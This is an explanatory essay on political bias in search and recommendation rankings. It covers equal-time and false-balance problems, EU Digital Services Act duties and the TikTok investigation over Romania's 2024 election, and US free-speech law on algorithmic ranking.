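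Someone would also have to rate new pages throughout the campaign, often within minutes of publication. If the search company did this, voters would have to trust it to judge the fairness of its own ranking. If a public authority did it, the government would be deciding which articles favour its opponents. Independent raters would largely avoid both problems, but campaigns would have strong reasons to challenge their ratings or to disguise attacks as friendly articles. Raters could also disagree in good faith, since an article about a candidate's plan to cut taxes might please one reader and alarm another.

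The rule is even harder to apply with more than two candidates. In Britain, voters elect a member of parliament, not a prime minister, and parties other than the Conservatives and Labour won about a third of the vote in 2015. A list that alternated between Cameron and Miliband would have left those parties out. Giving every candidate equal space would let someone with almost no support push serious contenders down the page. Allocating places by past results or polls would avoid that, but it would favour parties that are already popular. Damião and colleagues faced the same choice in their audit of European results, when they had to decide how many mentions each party should have received.

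It is also unclear which searches the rule would cover. Epstein and colleagues fixed the query so that it named both men. Someone who types only "Miliband" may only want his website, and half a page of results about Cameron would be a poor answer.

### Equal places for unequal evidence

Equal placement can itself give a false picture. Suppose there are 20 good pages about Hart and Lowe, of which 15 favour Hart because Lowe has mismanaged the town's finances, and 5 favour Lowe. On Kulshrestha and colleagues' scale from −1 to +1, the input bias is (15 − 5)/20 = +0.5. If a search engine alternates the results and each candidate comes first equally often, the output bias averages zero. The ranking bias is the output bias minus the input bias, or 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. By that measure, the equal-time rule has added a large bias towards Lowe.

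Journalists call this problem false balance. In a study of major American newspapers from 1988 to 2002, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that about half of the articles on global warming gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to it and the view that natural changes explain it. Scientists were not nearly so evenly divided. In medical searches, the same mistake could do direct harm, since Pogacar and colleagues found that students tended to follow the answer that most of the results supported.

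In an election, voters can disagree about values as well as facts, and no expert can certify the right choice. Equal placement is therefore more reasonable for a search comparing two candidates, such as "Hart or Lowe", than for a search about whether Lowe broke the law. A search company could alternate the candidates' own statements and leading endorsements while ranking factual reports by their quality. But the company would then have to decide which questions are factual, and campaigns would dispute those decisions too.

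Alternating the results is the more thorough remedy in the narrow case where there are two candidates and the slant of each page is known. Warning labels are less intrusive because they leave the search engine's order unchanged and let readers decide what to do about it. Both remedies require someone to rate the pages well.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union already regulates the risks that large ranking systems pose to elections, though it has not adopted an equal-time rule. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) sets extra duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

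The table lists the main duties. The articles on risk, audits and profiling are from the text the Council of the EU published in September 2022. The last column is based on a hypothetical case in which a search engine has ranked Hart's pages above Lowe's for every user.

| Duty | What the company must do | What would happen to Hart's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Election risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Assess negative effects on elections at least once a year and take reasonable, effective steps to reduce them | The company would have to address a serious risk, but it could choose how |
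| Audits (Article 37) | Pay an independent organisation to check its compliance every year | Auditors would examine how the company handled the risk, without having to certify a balanced list |
| Ranking criteria (Article 27) | Explain the main criteria in plain language | Readers might learn that popularity counts, but not that it favours Hart |
| Option without profiling (Article 38) | Offer a version that does not use a profile of the user | Nothing, because everyone already sees the same order |
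| Data access (Article 40) | Give researchers data for studying these risks | Researchers could expose the bias, but they could not order a change |

The first duty is the most relevant to the experiments. Companies must consider how the design of their algorithms affects elections, and whether outsiders could manipulate the service. The duty covers bias whether or not it is intended. But the DSA sets no limit on ranking bias and does not define a balanced result. A company can comply by assessing the risk carefully and taking reasonable measures, even if some bias remains.

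The duty to explain ranking criteria is narrower. Article 27, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to online platforms, which the DSA treats separately from search engines. It covers the ranking of videos on YouTube but does not, by its wording, cover Google Search. A separate 2019 EU regulation introduced a similar duty for search engines, mainly to help businesses that depend on their rankings. Commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) called Article 27 some progress, since companies had revealed little about how their recommendations work. A list of criteria would still not have helped participants in the 2015 experiments, who needed to know which candidate the order favoured.

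Sources differ on whether search engines must offer an option without profiling. The Council's text of Article 38 mentions only platforms, while a summary by the European Parliament includes search engines. The option would protect undecided voters from a biased ranking aimed only at them, but they would have to choose it, and few people have a reason to suspect that they are targets.

Access to data could do more to expose such targeting. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that Article 40 lets vetted researchers request internal data for work on systemic risks. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, which published Zweig's critique of the 2015 experiments, is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism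 by taking clicks from news sites.

In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same reason.

### TikTok and Romania's 2024 election

Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian candidate, was polling at about 5% before the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, but he finished first. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2025) attributes his rise partly to opaque campaign finance, influencers and the recommendation system of TikTok, which had 9 million users in Romania.

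The Commission acted quickly at first. On 29 November it asked TikTok for information, and on 5 December it ordered the company to preserve data about risks to elections. The next day Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round, relying partly on intelligence reports about a Russian influence operation. On 17 December the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok.

The European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) lists two subjects for the investigation: TikTok's recommendation system, especially the risk that coordinated fake accounts or automated tools could exploit it, and TikTok's policy on political advertisements and other paid political content. For both, the Commission planned to examine whether TikTok had dealt with risks specific to a country's language and region. It suspected breaches of Articles 34 and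 35.

Under these articles, the Commission has to prove that TikTok failed to assess the risk properly or to take adequate measures against it. It does not need to show that TikTok changed the result or wanted Georgescu to win. In October 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the aim was to ensure that the result reflected only the voters' choice, not to decide who should win (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026).

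The cause of Georgescu's prominence is still hard to establish. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) discusses a test by the campaign group Global Witness in which TikTok's feed favoured him. Fake accounts could have produced that result, but so could real users who found his videos interesting. According to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), TikTok later disclosed that a network of 27,217 accounts run through a seller of fake engagement had posted comments promoting him and a nationalist party. This shows that someone tried to manipulate the platform, but not how many voters the attempt influenced.

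The investigation had some effect before it reached any conclusion. Romania voted again in May 2025, with Georgescu barred from standing. Romania Insider's *TikTok established task force on presidential elections in Romania, EU Commissioner said* reports that TikTok improved its detection and labelling of political accounts, hired more Romanian-language experts, and added 120 people to an election task force. In March, Romania's regulator ran a stress test with platforms and civil society groups.

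The formal case has moved much more slowly. In January 2026 the Commission told two Romanian members of the European Parliament, who called the pace unacceptable, that it was still collecting facts. On 8 October it was still asking TikTok for a large amount of evidence. The DSA sets no deadline for such cases. By 6 November, almost two years after opening the case, the Commission had announced no finding about the Romanian election.

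During that time the Commission did issue preliminary findings against TikTok on other subjects. In February 2026 it objected to addictive features such as infinite scrolling, according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). Its July findings concerned the safety of minors, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, from November, directly concerns a recommendation system, but it deals with videos about sadness, isolation and body image that could harm users' mental health.

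The Romanian case shows how slowly the law can work when an election has a fixed date. The members of parliament asked for faster mechanisms, and the Commission can impose interim measures. Doing so during a campaign would be risky, though, because if the Commission ordered a platform to show fewer videos of a leading candidate and later turned out to be wrong, it would itself have interfered in the election.

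### Google Search and ChatGPT under European law

The Commission has done less about search engines. Its enforcement record, updated on 6 November 2026, lists four requests for information to Google Search since 2024 and no formal proceedings. The lack of proceedings does not show that Google's results are fair, because the Commission may lack evidence or have other priorities.

On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Its search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The duties will apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should then cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, including the possible effects on elections. The law would then cover the step where a biased ranking can influence a written answer. It is unclear how far the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't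 search the web.

Another approach is to weaken the dominance that worried Epstein and Robertson in 2015. With his 2023 Senate testimony, Epstein included an earlier article arguing that Google should have to make public its index, its database of web pages. In July 2026 the Commission adopted a less sweeping measure under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. It requires Google to share search data with rivals, and chatbots with search functions can qualify, according to Search Engine Journal. An American judge had ordered Google in September 2025 to share some of its search data with competitors. Stronger rivals would give voters other search results to compare, but no competition rule requires search engines to treat candidates evenly in those results.

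### Ranking as protected speech in the United States

An American equal-time rule for search would face a serious constitutional obstacle. In 2021 Florida passed a law that came close to such a rule. It barred large platforms from using algorithms to raise or lower the position of posts by or about political candidates, and its definitions covered search engines and search results. Texas passed a law the same year that prohibited large social media platforms from restricting posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws.

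In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on 1 July 2024, the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without finally upholding or striking down either law. All nine justices agreed to do so because the lower courts had looked mainly at a few familiar services and had not considered everything the laws might cover, such as private messages or online marketplaces.

In her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan also gave the lower courts guidance. She compared Facebook's news feed and YouTube's home page to a newspaper, because in each case a company selects and arranges other people's speech by its own standards for what to present. The First Amendment protects that activity even when an algorithm carries it out and the company excludes very little. A state therefore can't force a platform to change its selection to promote the state's "own vision of ideological balance". Justice Samuel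 Alito, writing for three justices, thought this part of the opinion went further than the case required.

The Court did not rule on search engines, although federal trial courts had already treated search rankings as protected opinion or editorial judgement in a case against Google in 2003 and one against the Chinese search engine Baidu in 2014. The majority also did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the company's own. Nor did it decide when a state may require platforms to explain their decisions, which depends partly on how heavy the burden is.

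The exception for algorithms that only follow users' behaviour could have the odd effect of making accidental bias in search rankings easier for a government to regulate than the deliberate manipulation that most alarmed Epstein. A search engine that deliberately put one candidate first would be expressing a preference, which the Constitution protects most clearly, while one that favoured a candidate only because its algorithm rewarded popular pages might have a weaker claim to protection.

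Older cases give little support to an equal-time rule outside broadcasting. American radio and television stations must give rival candidates equal opportunities to use their airtime, with exceptions for news. Courts have allowed such rules partly because broadcasters use scarce public frequencies. But in 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply to attacks in newspapers, even though many towns had only one paper. Defenders of a rule for Google would probably rely on later decisions that let Congress require cable companies to carry local television stations. Courts reached those decisions to protect competition and access to free television, whereas a rule about candidates would address the political balance of what people read.

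A law requiring Google to disclose its ranking criteria or give researchers data would probably be more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than a law dictating the order of its results. Warnings from an independent browser extension would avoid that problem, because the extension's maker would also be exercising a right to speak.

State laws on feeds have more often concerned children. In 2024 California passed a law that restricts personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent, but does not protect adult voters from biased rankings. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand while the case continued. The court thought that whether a personalised feed is expressive could depend on how its algorithm works, a question *Moody* had left open.

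Officials who suspect political bias have turned to consumer protection law. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into what it called censorship by technology platforms, and asked users to describe their experiences. That year, Missouri's attorney general proposed a rule that would require large social media companies to let users choose an outside content moderator. In February 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Apple about reports that Apple News favoured left-leaning outlets. He accepted that the FTC could not dictate Apple's choice of news, but warned that Apple might be breaking the law if its selection contradicted its terms of service or its customers' reasonable expectations.

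A rule against deceiving consumers would require a search company to be honest about how it ranks results, but not to treat candidates equally. If a company denied re-ranking results to manipulate users, as Google did in 2015, but secretly favoured a candidate, the FTC could argue that it was deceiving its customers. If the company announced that it ranked results to favour a particular candidate, that argument would largely disappear, even though the ranking might still sway undecided voters.
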